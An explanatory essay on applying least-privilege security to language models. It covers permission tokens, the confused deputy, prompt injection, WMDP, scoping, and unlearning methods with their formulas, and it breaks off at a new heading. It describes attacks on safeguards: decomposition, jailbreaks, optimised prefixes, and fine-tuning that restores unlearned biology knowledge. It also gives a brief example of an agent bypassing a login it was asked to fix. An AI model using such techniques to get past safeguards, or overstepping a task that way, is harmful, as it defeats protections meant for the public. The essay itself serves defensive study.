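# Applying least privilege to a language model's own knowledge and skills

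## Permissions, ambient authority and the parts of a language model

Least privilege is a rule of computer security under which each user and program gets only the access its task needs. Developers already apply it to AI agents, which are language models that can operate tools such as a mailbox, a calendar or a payment system. For example, an agent that only summarises email does not need a tool for sending it. The model inside the agent is harder to limit, because training gives it some knowledge of law, chemistry, programming and many other subjects, all of which stays available on every request, whatever the task. Researchers have tried training unwanted knowledge out of the model, keeping it out of the training data, putting it in parts that an operator can detach, and moving it to a database outside the model. Judging these machine learning methods by a security standard takes some vocabulary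 from both fields.

Security and AI researchers use the word "capability" differently. In security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" which proves that whoever presents it may use the object named on it. AI researchers use the word for what a model can do, such as writing code or answering questions on virology. "Permission token" is a clearer name for the ticket, "skill" for what a model can do, and "knowledge" for what it can state from its training.

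### Access control and ambient authority

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines who may do what to which resource. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation agents, so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Under the rule of least privilege, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule's main purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors. It also reduces the number of programs to audit if somebody misuses a privilege, because fewer could have been responsible.

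Two other principles in the same paper also matter for language models. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system denies access by default and grants it only for stated reasons. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer this to a list of prohibitions because a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks somebody, who complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions leaves something open and may go unnoticed for a long time. Developers face the same choice with a model, where they can keep only the subjects on a list or remove only those subjects.

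Everyday systems often fall short of least privilege. When a program on a Unix system opens a file, it passes the file's name to a function called open() and presents no credential. The operating system allows or refuses the call based on the permissions of the user who started the program. A text editor that a clerk starts to correct one letter can therefore reach every file that the clerk can reach. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this ambient authority, which is authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when an entitled person walks up to it.

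### The confused deputy

Besides giving a program excess reach, ambient authority can lead it to use its own permissions to carry out a user's request. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. Staff later changed the compiler to record statistics on language feature use in a file called (SYSX)STAT, and gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL. One user learned the name of that file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

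The obvious repairs don't work. The compiler can't reject every file outside the user's directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't reject every file in SYSX either, because some users have legitimate access to files there. A special rule for the billing file leaves the other sensitive files exposed and needs updating whenever someone adds another. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and its user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they included fourteen logical operators.

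Hardy argues that the compiler was a deputy for two parties. It had authority from the user who ran it and from its licence, but it could not state which authority a particular write should rely on. Permission tokens remove this ambiguity because each token both identifies a file and authorises writing to it. The staff would give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and each user would supply a token for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing records could not make the compiler write to them, even if the user knew the file's name.

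This protection depends on each token staying tied to its purpose. Miller and colleagues point out that a program that pools its tokens and tries each one on every resource can still be tricked, even though it has no ambient authority. Hardy's case cannot arise because nobody can name a resource without also supplying the authority to use it.

The holder of a permission token can also pass on a weaker version of it, which security engineers call attenuation. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* treats read-only access to a password file as full access to a different object, a "facet" of the file that only responds to queries. The same construction lets the holder withdraw access later. In the version that Miller and colleagues describe, Alice gives Bob a token for a forwarding object that relays his messages to the resource, and she keeps the control that stops the relaying. If she stops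 it, Bob still has his token but can no longer use it to reach the resource.

### A hospital appointment assistant

Suppose a hospital puts an assistant on its website to help patients with their appointments. A language model reads the patient's message, calls a calendar tool and writes a reply. It needs to see which times are free and when this patient is due, but it doesn't need to book, move or cancel anything, because a clerk does that.

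The hospital's calendar accepts four operations (read, create, move and cancel) on the diaries of every clinic, and the administrator holds a permission token for all of them. The administrator attenuates this permission by placing a small program in front of the calendar that relays read requests and returns an error for everything else. The assistant gets a token for the program and none for the calendar itself. When a patient logs in, the system narrows the token further, to free slots and that patient's entries, and makes it expire at the end of the session. If the model produces a request to cancel all of Monday's appointments, for whatever reason, the request fails.

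The narrowing at login matters as much as the read-only rule. Without it, the tool would run with the hospital's right to read every diary and would accept any patient number the model supplied, the same problem Hardy's compiler had. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes this gap in software for building agents. A developer chooses which tools the agent sees, but nothing checks each call, so a refund tool may accept whatever amount and destination the model fills in. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* applies Hardy's lesson to agents, requiring that a request carry the resource's name and the authority to use it together. For secrets such as passwords and access keys, *CapSeal* (2026) ties permission tokens to a session and lets the agent use a secret through a controlled program without ever receiving it.

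Language models need this care more than compilers do because they take in instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email can work as a command. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that current defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It therefore suggests viewing the attack as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

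Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a defence that leaves this weakness in place but limits its consequences. Their system hides tools that send, delete or pay until the task requires them and a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation, has authorised the step. On their benchmark, and again with seven commercially hosted models, it stopped the injected calls to high-risk tools that it targeted, and the agents still completed tasks that needed authorisation. The defence failed when the attacker's text could forge the authorisation. It also doesn't prevent bad arguments to a tool that the agent may legitimately use, or restrict what the model learned in training, which on one view is itself a form of authority.

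### Weights, adapters and context

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers mostly arranged in matrices. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next piece of text across a huge general collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Full fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many numbers as the model itself (175 billion for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). A company that wants a hundred specialised versions therefore has to store a hundred complete models.

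Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids that cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the pretrained weights and train only a small addition, an adapter. Take one matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. The adapter consists of a matrix B with d rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer's output h changes from W₀x to

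h = W₀x + BAx

The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two add together, but it takes far fewer numbers to write down. With d and k both at 12,288, the width of GPT-3, W₀ has about 151 million entries. At rank 4, B and A together have 98,304. Training starts with B at zero, so at first the adapter changes nothing. (In practice a constant, α/r, scales the added term.)

For GPT-3, with adapters of rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in each layer, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file for each version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions then take about 354 gigabytes in all, instead of 35 terabytes. An operator can switch versions by subtracting BA to recover W₀, then adding another pair, B′A′. That makes an adapter the nearest thing inside a model to a file that an operator can give to one user and withhold from another. But subtracting BA removes only the adapter's contribution,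 and anything in W₀ stays. Merging the adapter into W₀ keeps the model fast but makes it awkward to serve users with different adapters in the same batch. Keeping the adapters separate allows that, with some delay.

Information can also reach a model through its context window, without any change to the weights. The context window is the text the model receives as input for one request, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in a database and copies them into that window. The hospital might keep its opening hours and its leaflets on preparing for a scan in such a database, and use ordinary access control to limit which passages the search program may fetch for each patient.

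Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model's weights. It usually needs two collections of text, a forget set representing what the model should lose and a retain set representing what it should keep. For the hospital's model, the forget set might contain papers on making viruses more transmissible, and the retain set might contain ordinary prose and texts on general medicine. Training then changes the model's behaviour on the forget set while keeping it steady on the retain set.

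### Measuring hazardous knowledge with WMDP

Many experiments on restricting knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a public measure of dangerous knowledge that would not itself teach anyone to build a weapon. Their questions therefore cover material related to the dangerous knowledge: precursors, such as research on enhancing pathogens, which comes before the design of new viruses; neighbouring topics in chemistry; and single components of a cyberweapon, such as its trigger. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 four-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, gives the split as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

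Random guessing scores 25%, so a successful restriction should lower a model's score towards that figure. Current unrestricted models score far above it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores from 58.6% to 78.2% on the chemistry questions. A successful restriction should also preserve general knowledge, which researchers often check with MMLU, a test of roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law.

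According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A low score can also come from a model that has merely learned to pick wrong answer letters.

Models can also answer some multiple-choice questions correctly from the choices alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, found that three models all answered 405 of the biology questions correctly when they saw only the four choices. If the models had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20. The study set those 405 questions aside and kept the other 868 as a stricter version of the test, which better measures biology knowledge.

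### Three adversaries

Whether a restriction holds depends on what the person trying to get around it can do. Three cases cover most of the experiments.

- **Someone who can only send prompts.** For the hospital this is anyone who types into the chat box. They can rephrase, insist, invent a role for the model or search automatically for odd strings of text that get past its refusals, but they see only the replies.
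- **Someone who can also supply documents.** A patient uploads a referral letter with instructions hidden in it, or an outsider plants text on a page that the assistant retrieves. This person can bring in knowledge that the model lacks as well as commands, and may never talk to the assistant directly. Iyer and Babu assume an attacker of this kind, who can plant text in emails, files and web pages but cannot change the developer's instructions or call a tool directly.
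- **Someone who holds the weights.** The developer may have published them, or a thief may have copied them. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface has part of this power, although the provider can still inspect the training examples and can apply unlearning afterwards, as Li and colleagues propose.

The attenuated calendar token is effective against all three, because the calendar is behind the hospital's own server and a copy of the model gives no access to it. The knowledge in the weights is more exposed, because someone with a copy can switch off any filter around the model, detach an adapter or train a new one, and keep fine-tuning for as long as their budget allows.

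## The argument that knowledge in the weights works like a permission

A language model's knowledge may be open to its users much as a clerk's files are open to any program that the clerk starts. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, observe that providers put the same model, with the same knowledge, in front of every user, and they conclude that least privilege should apply inside the model. Adding the idea of ambient authority to their point gives an argument in four steps:

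1. Every request runs on the same weights.
2. Refusal training and filters judge the request. They do not check for a permission token.
3. So anyone who phrases a request acceptably can use the knowledge, as a program can use a file by naming it.
4. Least privilege should therefore apply to knowledge as well as to tools.

### Shared weights

A provider usually runs a model behind one endpoint, a server address where all users' software sends requests. Rauba and colleagues consider this natural, since a separate model for each user would be inefficient and costly. But they argue that it removes a barrier to developing a biological weapon, which used to require a very high level of education, possibly a doctorate. A model that explains things step by step offers the same help to everyone who can reach the endpoint.

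By late 2026 the claim about shared weights is only partly true. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals more help than the public gets. At its upper level, Daybreak Red, some customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model that the public can't query. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI trains its Cyber models to be better at security work as well as to refuse less of it. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, more than five times as many as in a July study that used GPT-5.6 Sol.

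This separation covers only what the special model can do beyond the ordinary one. Whatever OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra learned about breaking into computers is in its weights for all users. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, doesn't use a special model. OpenAI describes it as reduced refusals on some of the models that the public also uses. The claim therefore holds for any one model but not for a provider's whole range of products.

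### What refusals and filters check

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that classify the model's inputs and outputs. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives an example of a question that defeats both: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might somebody who wants a virus to escape the immune system. The right response depends on who is asking and why, but the safeguards have only the user's own account, which may be false. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones.

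Wybitul proposes asking for evidence from outside the conversation. A provider would sort sensitive material into categories and set a requirement for each, perhaps an identity check for gene-editing protocols and a biosafety certificate for viral surface proteins. Wybitul estimates that even a very blunt version, requiring verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries.

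Providers have since built something similar for cybersecurity. Software that calls OpenAI's models can state in each request whether it wants standard refusals, Daybreak Blue or Daybreak Red. With models before GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that leaves out the setting gets the highest level the customer holds, which is ambient authority because the customer never selected that level. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a request gets standard refusals. OpenAI also limits each Daybreak Blue approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, which administrators of larger accounts assign to a role or a workspace. Anthropic advises customers with several tiers to treat each grant "like any other privileged access".

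So the claim that safeguards never check for a token is out of date, at least in this field. Strictly, these approvals are more like a list of trusted accounts than tokens, because the holder can't independently pass a weaker version to an outsider. But an approval only changes how readily the model answers and doesn't change the weights, so someone without approval who words a request well enough to get past the ordinary safeguards can use the same skill as an approved customer of the same model.

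### Phrasing a request and naming a file

The comparison with Unix is fairly good, but Unix checks whether a user may have a file before opening it. For most subjects, a public chatbot has no such list of permissions, so every user gets whatever the safeguards let through. On the other hand, a clever phrasing works only some of the time, whereas a correct file name works every time. Filters stop many attempts, though Siddiqui and colleagues stress that a classifier can't guarantee it will stop the next one.

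Attackers can also avoid asking for anything that looks forbidden. They can split a question that the safeguards would block into several ordinary questions that the model would answer, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack. The model is then in the position of Hardy's compiler, because nothing in the request shows whether the person asking has a right to the knowledge.

An agent may use a skill that nobody requested. If a user asks it to repair a broken login page, it might bypass the login instead, and a filter that checks only the request would not catch this.

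### Casper's case for scoping

Even if access to a model's knowledge is a kind of ambient authority, least privilege is justified only if unneeded knowledge causes some harm and restricting it would cause less.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that knowledge a model doesn't need can cause harm. Developers had trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users kept finding prompts that got around the training, and fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could undo it. Casper explained that fine-tuning mostly puts a thin wrapper around skills the model already has from pretraining. He therefore proposed that a model for a high-stakes setting should know only what its application needs. This wouldn't require very narrow AI, because those needs could still be broad.

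Casper favored scoping mainly as protection against failures that nobody has thought of. A developer can't test for a hidden trigger they don't suspect, but a model that lacks a skill can't misuse it, whatever the trigger. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege. The argument holds only if the model really lacks the skill, so Casper's tests for a scoped model include fine-tuning that tries to bring the skill back.

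A developer can scope a model with an allow-list, which keeps what the application needs and makes the model incapable of everything else, or with a block-list, which removes only the named subjects. Casper called these passive and active scoping. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred to deny access by default, which favours the allow-list. But an allow-list is much harder to write for a model. The hospital's calendar has only four operations, whereas nobody could list everything that goes into understanding a patient's message. Casper also warned that a model trained only on strictly curated data might not be capable enough for many uses. A block-list can be written down, as the three subjects of the WMDP benchmark show, but it protects much less against surprises.

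How well the comparison to a permission holds also depends on what the developer wants to remove. Casper separated facts, such as the ingredients of a weapon, from tendencies, such as dishonesty, and from skills, such as writing a certain type of code. Facts are the most like files. A fact often links two definite things, such as the Eiffel Tower and Paris, and researchers have built tools that try to edit the link. Programming doesn't reduce to a list of facts, so deleting facts one by one may leave the skill in place. Tendencies fit the idea of a permission badly. A provider might reasonably give one customer access to virology knowledge and deny it to another, but it presumably wants the model to be honest with both.

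### Where knowledge stops resembling a file

The cost of restriction is harder to judge, because several properties of knowledge make it difficult to withhold.

People can copy knowledge. Alice can revoke Bob's token, but she can't take back what he has already read. This is true of any readable file, so the analogy still holds on this point. Withdrawing someone's access to a model also limits only their future use of it. The problem is larger with models because a user can collect many replies and train another model on them, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September 2026 post on disrupting a coordinated campaign of this kind.

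Knowledge also comes in degrees, as the spread of WMDP scores shows. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models that keep a subject in a removable module. Raising the module's contribution smoothly from zero to one brought the skill back to its normal level without affecting general performance. An operator could in principle grant a subject at half strength, but it is unclear what that would mean in practice. An administrator knows exactly what read-only access to a calendar permits, but can judge only roughly from a score of 40% on a virology test what the model could help somebody do.

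Withholding a piece of knowledge from a model may not work, since the model can sometimes infer it from its remaining knowledge.

The most serious difference is probably the lack of a single gate. Every attempt to open a file goes through the operating system, which makes complete mediation possible. An ordinary model has no component that controls access to its knowledge of virology. The weights that help it explain a vaccine leaflet may also help it plan an experiment on a virus, and an output filter can check only the finished text. Wybitul suggested building a gate by concentrating each sensitive subject in an expert module and having an outside program stop the reply if that module activated for a user without the right credentials. An attacker who kept the module from activating would evade the check but lose the knowledge in it. This proposal was purely theoretical in 2025. Roland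 and colleagues have since trained modules that an operator turns on or off in advance. They concede that no method may be able to cleanly separate wanted and unwanted skills that overlap heavily.

An operator therefore can't attach a token to each piece of knowledge and rely on it as the hospital relies on its calendar token. Least privilege is still a sensible aim, because a model that is bad at something its task doesn't require can do less damage by mistake or under attack. But the operator has to measure how far a restriction holds, and against whom, because the system's design doesn't guarantee it. Wybitul's point about evidence from outside the conversation still applies, since it doesn't depend on how a model stores what it knows.

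Some critics reject even the weaker form because they think knowledge in a large model is too diffuse to remove without damaging its general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that making a skill harder to access is worthwhile in itself. Somebody with unlimited resources, the weights and the training data may recover it, but most realistic attackers have much less to work with. This seems right, but the value of any particular restriction then depends on how much harder it makes access.

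### Absolute limits or access for those who need it

People who agree that some skills need restricting can still disagree about whether anyone should have access to them. Siddiqui and colleagues want hard limits that apply in every context. They distinguish alignment, which tries to make a model follow human intentions and values, from what they call capability control, which fixes what the system may never do. Alignment has to consider context, because a reply that suits a classroom may be wrong or illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by inventing a context, such as a classroom, but that doesn't help them against a limit that applies everywhere. For example, Siddiqui and colleagues would deny everyone detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal. To enforce such limits, they would combine controls on the training data, the weights and the finished system, since each can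 fail on its own.

Roland and colleagues start with the concern that a universal limit on a skill would hurt people who have a legitimate need for it. The knowledge needed to manufacture a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop a biological weapon, so a developer who can only release a skill to everyone or to no one does harm either way. They cite Saltzer and Schroeder and propose serving dual-use skills only in trusted deployments with a legitimate need. Ideally, they would train a separate model for each set of permitted skills, but that is too expensive, so they look for a way to get several skill profiles from a single training run.

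Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of examples. Hardly anybody needs step-by-step help making a pathogen deadlier, but many people have legitimate uses for knowledge of the domains in Roland and colleagues' experiments, which include virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Least privilege can accommodate both positions, because it implies that nobody should get a skill that no task requires.

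The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust access controls. To serve a skill to a few people, a provider has to keep it somewhere, and then someone can steal it or gain access through a badly checked application. Removing the skill from every model avoids that risk but also denies it to the vaccine researchers. Siddiqui and colleagues describe dual use as an open challenge and accept that a capable model often has to retain knowledge that carries some risk. The right choice probably varies by subject, depending mainly on how many people need the skill and how much damage one wrongly approved user could do.

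Even when verification works, it links people's real identities to sensitive questions. Wybitul points out that a scheme built on professional certificates may also exclude legitimate researchers in countries where those certificates aren't available.

Practice in cybersecurity mixes the two positions. Anthropic lets organisations with Red Team Access approve up to 75 people for work such as penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access, which covers critical systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. These limits are absolute, but they apply to how people use the model's skills. Somebody who can test a bank's defences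 has most of the skill needed to attack the bank, so removing that skill from the model would stop the tester as well.

### Can a model recognise harm that it knows nothing about?

An early objection to Casper's proposal was that a model can't recognise harm it knows nothing about. A model that has never seen a fraudulent email might help a fraudster polish one, and a model with no knowledge of nerve agents might help somebody order the ingredients.

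This point has some merit. Siddiqui and colleagues cite researchers who argue that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the training data can make a model harder to control later, because its internal representations of that behaviour are less developed.

One reply is to keep the harmful text in the training data and label it. The model learns to tell good examples from bad ones, and in use the developer has it produce only the good kind. Siddiqui and colleagues describe modifying unwanted data, instead of just filtering it out, as a common strategy, and report claims that it often performs better. But labeling is a weak form of least privilege, because the knowledge is still in the weights, and anybody who has them can ask for the bad kind or train the preference away.

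Switchable restrictions can keep knowledge available for recognising harm while withholding it from users. If an operator can turn a subject on or off for each request, virology can be off in the model that talks to the public and on in a second copy that screens the conversation. If the second copy can return only "allow" or "block", users could learn only a little of what it knows, by seeing which requests it blocks. This is similar to the password file in *Paradigm Regained*, which only responds to queries. The screening copy also has to be about as capable as the model it screens, and providers sometimes economise on it. Wybitul notes that the need for quick replies can leave a gap in ability between the two, which attackers can exploit.

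The objection is also stronger for some subjects than for others. A model can probably recognize that a question is about making a virus more transmissible without knowing how to do it, but spotting fraud or manipulation depends mostly on knowing how the trick works.

### The appointment assistant's knowledge

The hospital's assistant runs on a general model that can discuss virology with any user and write code for them. The calendar token limits what the assistant can do with appointments, but it doesn't stop a patient from using the chat box to get help with malware. The model's refusals and any filters can rely only on the patient's wording, because a hospital login proves only that the user is a patient.

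Programmes such as Daybreak don't help, since OpenAI tells customers not to enable Daybreak for customer-facing applications. They could even make matters worse. Suppose the hospital's security team has approval for Daybreak Blue, and a colleague sets up the appointment assistant in the same approved project, on one of the earlier models that Daybreak Blue covers. If the assistant's requests leave out the access setting, it will refuse fewer requests from patients, just as it would for the security team, although nobody decided that it should. Putting the assistant in a separate project would prevent this.

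Deciding what the assistant ought to know is harder than deciding which tools it ought to have. An allow-list of dates, clinic names and ordinary courtesies would be too narrow if a patient wrote that they had chest pain and wanted to move Monday's appointment to next week. The assistant should tell that patient to call an ambulance, which takes some medical knowledge. A short block-list is safer, since scheduling appointments doesn't require knowing how to enhance a virus or write an exploit.

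The benefit of that block-list is modest while the assistant's only tool is a read-only calendar, because the remaining danger is in what it might tell people. The benefit would grow if the hospital later allowed the assistant to run code, since an instruction hidden in a referral letter could then make the model use its security skills to attack the hospital's network. Writing the block-list into the assistant's prompt would not remove those skills, because that requires changing the weights.

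## Unlearning: removing knowledge from a trained model

To remove a subject from a finished model, a developer usually trains the model a little more, which costs far less than training a new one on filtered data. This unlearning affects everyone who uses that copy of the model, so a provider that wants vaccine researchers to keep access to the subject has to maintain a second copy. Afterwards the model usually does badly on questions about the subject. The knowledge may be gone, or the extra training may only have stopped the model from expressing it.

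### Suppression and removal

Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, and a small amount of further training, or sometimes a well-chosen prompt, brings it back. If the knowledge has been removed, the model has to learn it again from material that contains it. Suppression is similar to deleting a file on many computers, where the system removes the file's directory entry but leaves the contents on the disk until something overwrites them.

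Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. They take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y stand for the answer, θ for the weights of the trained model and U for the unlearning procedure. The procedure fully removes the fact if and only if

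I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, its weights after unlearning would look the same, apart from the chance variation in any training run.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that give almost no help in guessing one another, unlearn all of them, and divide them at random into two sets, T and V. Then they fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V. If it now answers the questions in V, the answers were still in its weights after unlearning, because it could not have learned them from T. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after this fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning.

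A high recovery rate is strong evidence that unlearning only suppressed the facts, but a low rate doesn't prove that it removed them. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might leave V hidden. The test also works only for separate facts. Programming, for example, is hard to split into a T and a V that share nothing, because practice on some tasks helps with others.

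For a skill, a better comparison is with a model that never had it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call such a model an oracle. It has the same design as the unlearned model and the same training data, minus everything directly related to the unwanted skill. Researchers fine-tune both models on the same examples. If the unlearned model picks up the skill much faster, some of the skill was still in its weights. Without an oracle, the speed of relearning is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how fast a model that never had the skill would have learned it.

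### What a scoped model has to withstand

*Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* (Casper, 2023) sets out tests for a scoped model, using the example of a model that should know nothing useful for bioterrorism. The model should fail an exam on making new pathogens, even if the questions are in a language that is rare in its training data. It should still fail under jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and after fine-tuning on small amounts of data, including data on dual-use biology.

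Casper also wanted the restriction to hold when a model receives research papers in its context window. The model may repeat their contents, but it shouldn't be good at doing anything new with them. Its internal state shouldn't reveal the knowledge either. It would be a bad sign if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads this state, to tell whether a described procedure for making a weapon would work.

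The model must still be useful, so it should pass a school-level biology exam and remain a good general assistant. It should also be safer than an ordinary model prompted to pretend ignorance. Casper considered this an easy standard to meet.

Researchers use some of these tests more than others. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), finds that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts. Work on robust unlearning mostly tests models by fine-tuning them. The open-book exam gets much less attention than prompting or fine-tuning.

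### How the main methods work

Most methods add a term for the forget set to one for the retain set, and they differ mainly in the forget-set term. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents several of these terms in a common notation. Let π_θ(x) be the probability that the current model gives a text x, π₀(x) the probability that the original model gave it, and E the average over the forget set. Training lowers the loss L.

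Gradient ascent makes the forget set less probable:

L = E[log π_θ(x)]

Gradient ascent reverses pretraining by training the model to assign a lower probability to the text it should forget. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it long after the text has become improbable, and the damage can spread until the model breaks down on other subjects too. A common version called gradient difference counteracts this by adding the ordinary training loss on the retain set.

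Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, makes the push weaker as it succeeds:

L = −(2/β) E[log σ(−β log(π_θ(x)/π₀(x)))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. With r as the ratio π_θ(x)/π₀(x), the loss simplifies to (2/β) E[log(1 + r^β)], which can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as the previous method's, except that each text's contribution is multiplied by a weight of 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The weight is 1 at the start, when r is 1. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it drops to about 0.4 once the text is a million times less probable than at the start.

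Entropy maximisation trains the model to be completely uncertain. For each position in a forget text, let p be the model's distribution over the next piece of text and q the uniform distribution over a vocabulary of N pieces. The loss is a divergence between them, which can take the form

KL(p‖q) = log N − H(p)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Lowering the divergence raises the entropy, until the model treats every continuation as equally likely.

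Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP benchmark, works on the model's activations instead of its output. Activations are the vectors that each layer computes and passes on. If h(t) is the activation at position t in a chosen layer, the forget term is

L = E[Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

where u is a random vector and c sets its length. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. When a text resembles the forget set, the later layers receive something close to noise, and the model often writes gibberish.

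Circuit breaking also changes activations but has no random target. It trains the activations for unwanted text to become perpendicular to their original values. Xiao and colleagues give the formula for a close relative, MLP Breaking, which does this to the outputs of the MLP layers, where much of a model's factual knowledge seems to be:

L = E[Σ_t max(0, ⟨h(t), h₀(t)⟩ / ‖h₀(t)‖²)]

The fraction is 1 when an output h(t) equals its original value h₀(t), and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The maximum stops training from pushing the output past that point. Researchers have also combined circuit breaking with filtered training data.

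### The tests of 2024

Deeb and Roger applied their test mainly to Meta's Llama 3 8B. They used gradient difference, RMU, and training on random wrong answers to unlearn three kinds of fact from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, categories of MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They then retrained the model on 628 facts for at most six passes and held back another 157 as V. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method.

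When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the years, so the need to preserve the retain set was probably not what limited the methods.

The exception was knowledge that Deeb and Roger had added themselves by fine-tuning the model on random birthdays for invented people. When they then applied unlearning to the birthdays, the recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and is therefore easier to reverse. TOFU, a popular benchmark, consists of questions about 200 invented authors, which a model also has to learn by fine-tuning, so good results on it may not carry over to virology that a model learned in pretraining.

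Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* whether unlearning is any better than teaching a model to refuse. They compared RMU and NPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In this case, the preferred answer was a refusal. They applied each method to Zephyr-7B, an open model that initially scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

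| Accuracy on WMDP biology (%) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| With selected directions deleted from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| With an optimised prefix before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Answers read from inside the network | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

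The ten examples had no overlap with the forget set, so they can't have taught the model hazardous biology. A thousand such examples restored the full score for all three methods. Deleting directions or adding a prefix doesn't change the weights, so whatever these attacks recovered must have survived the unlearning.

Both unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, did better than refusal training when Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the internal layers, so they come closer to passing Casper's test of the internals. But RMU's near-perfect result against this attack poorly predicted its resistance to the others. NPO was the most robust of the three methods overall, though it lowered the MMLU score by six points, while RMU lowered it by only one.

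A recovered test score can also overstate what an attacker gets. With the best prefixes, the RMU model picked many right answers but didn't always regain the ability to hold a conversation, and when it did, its replies were often wrong and overconfident.

### Questions in another form

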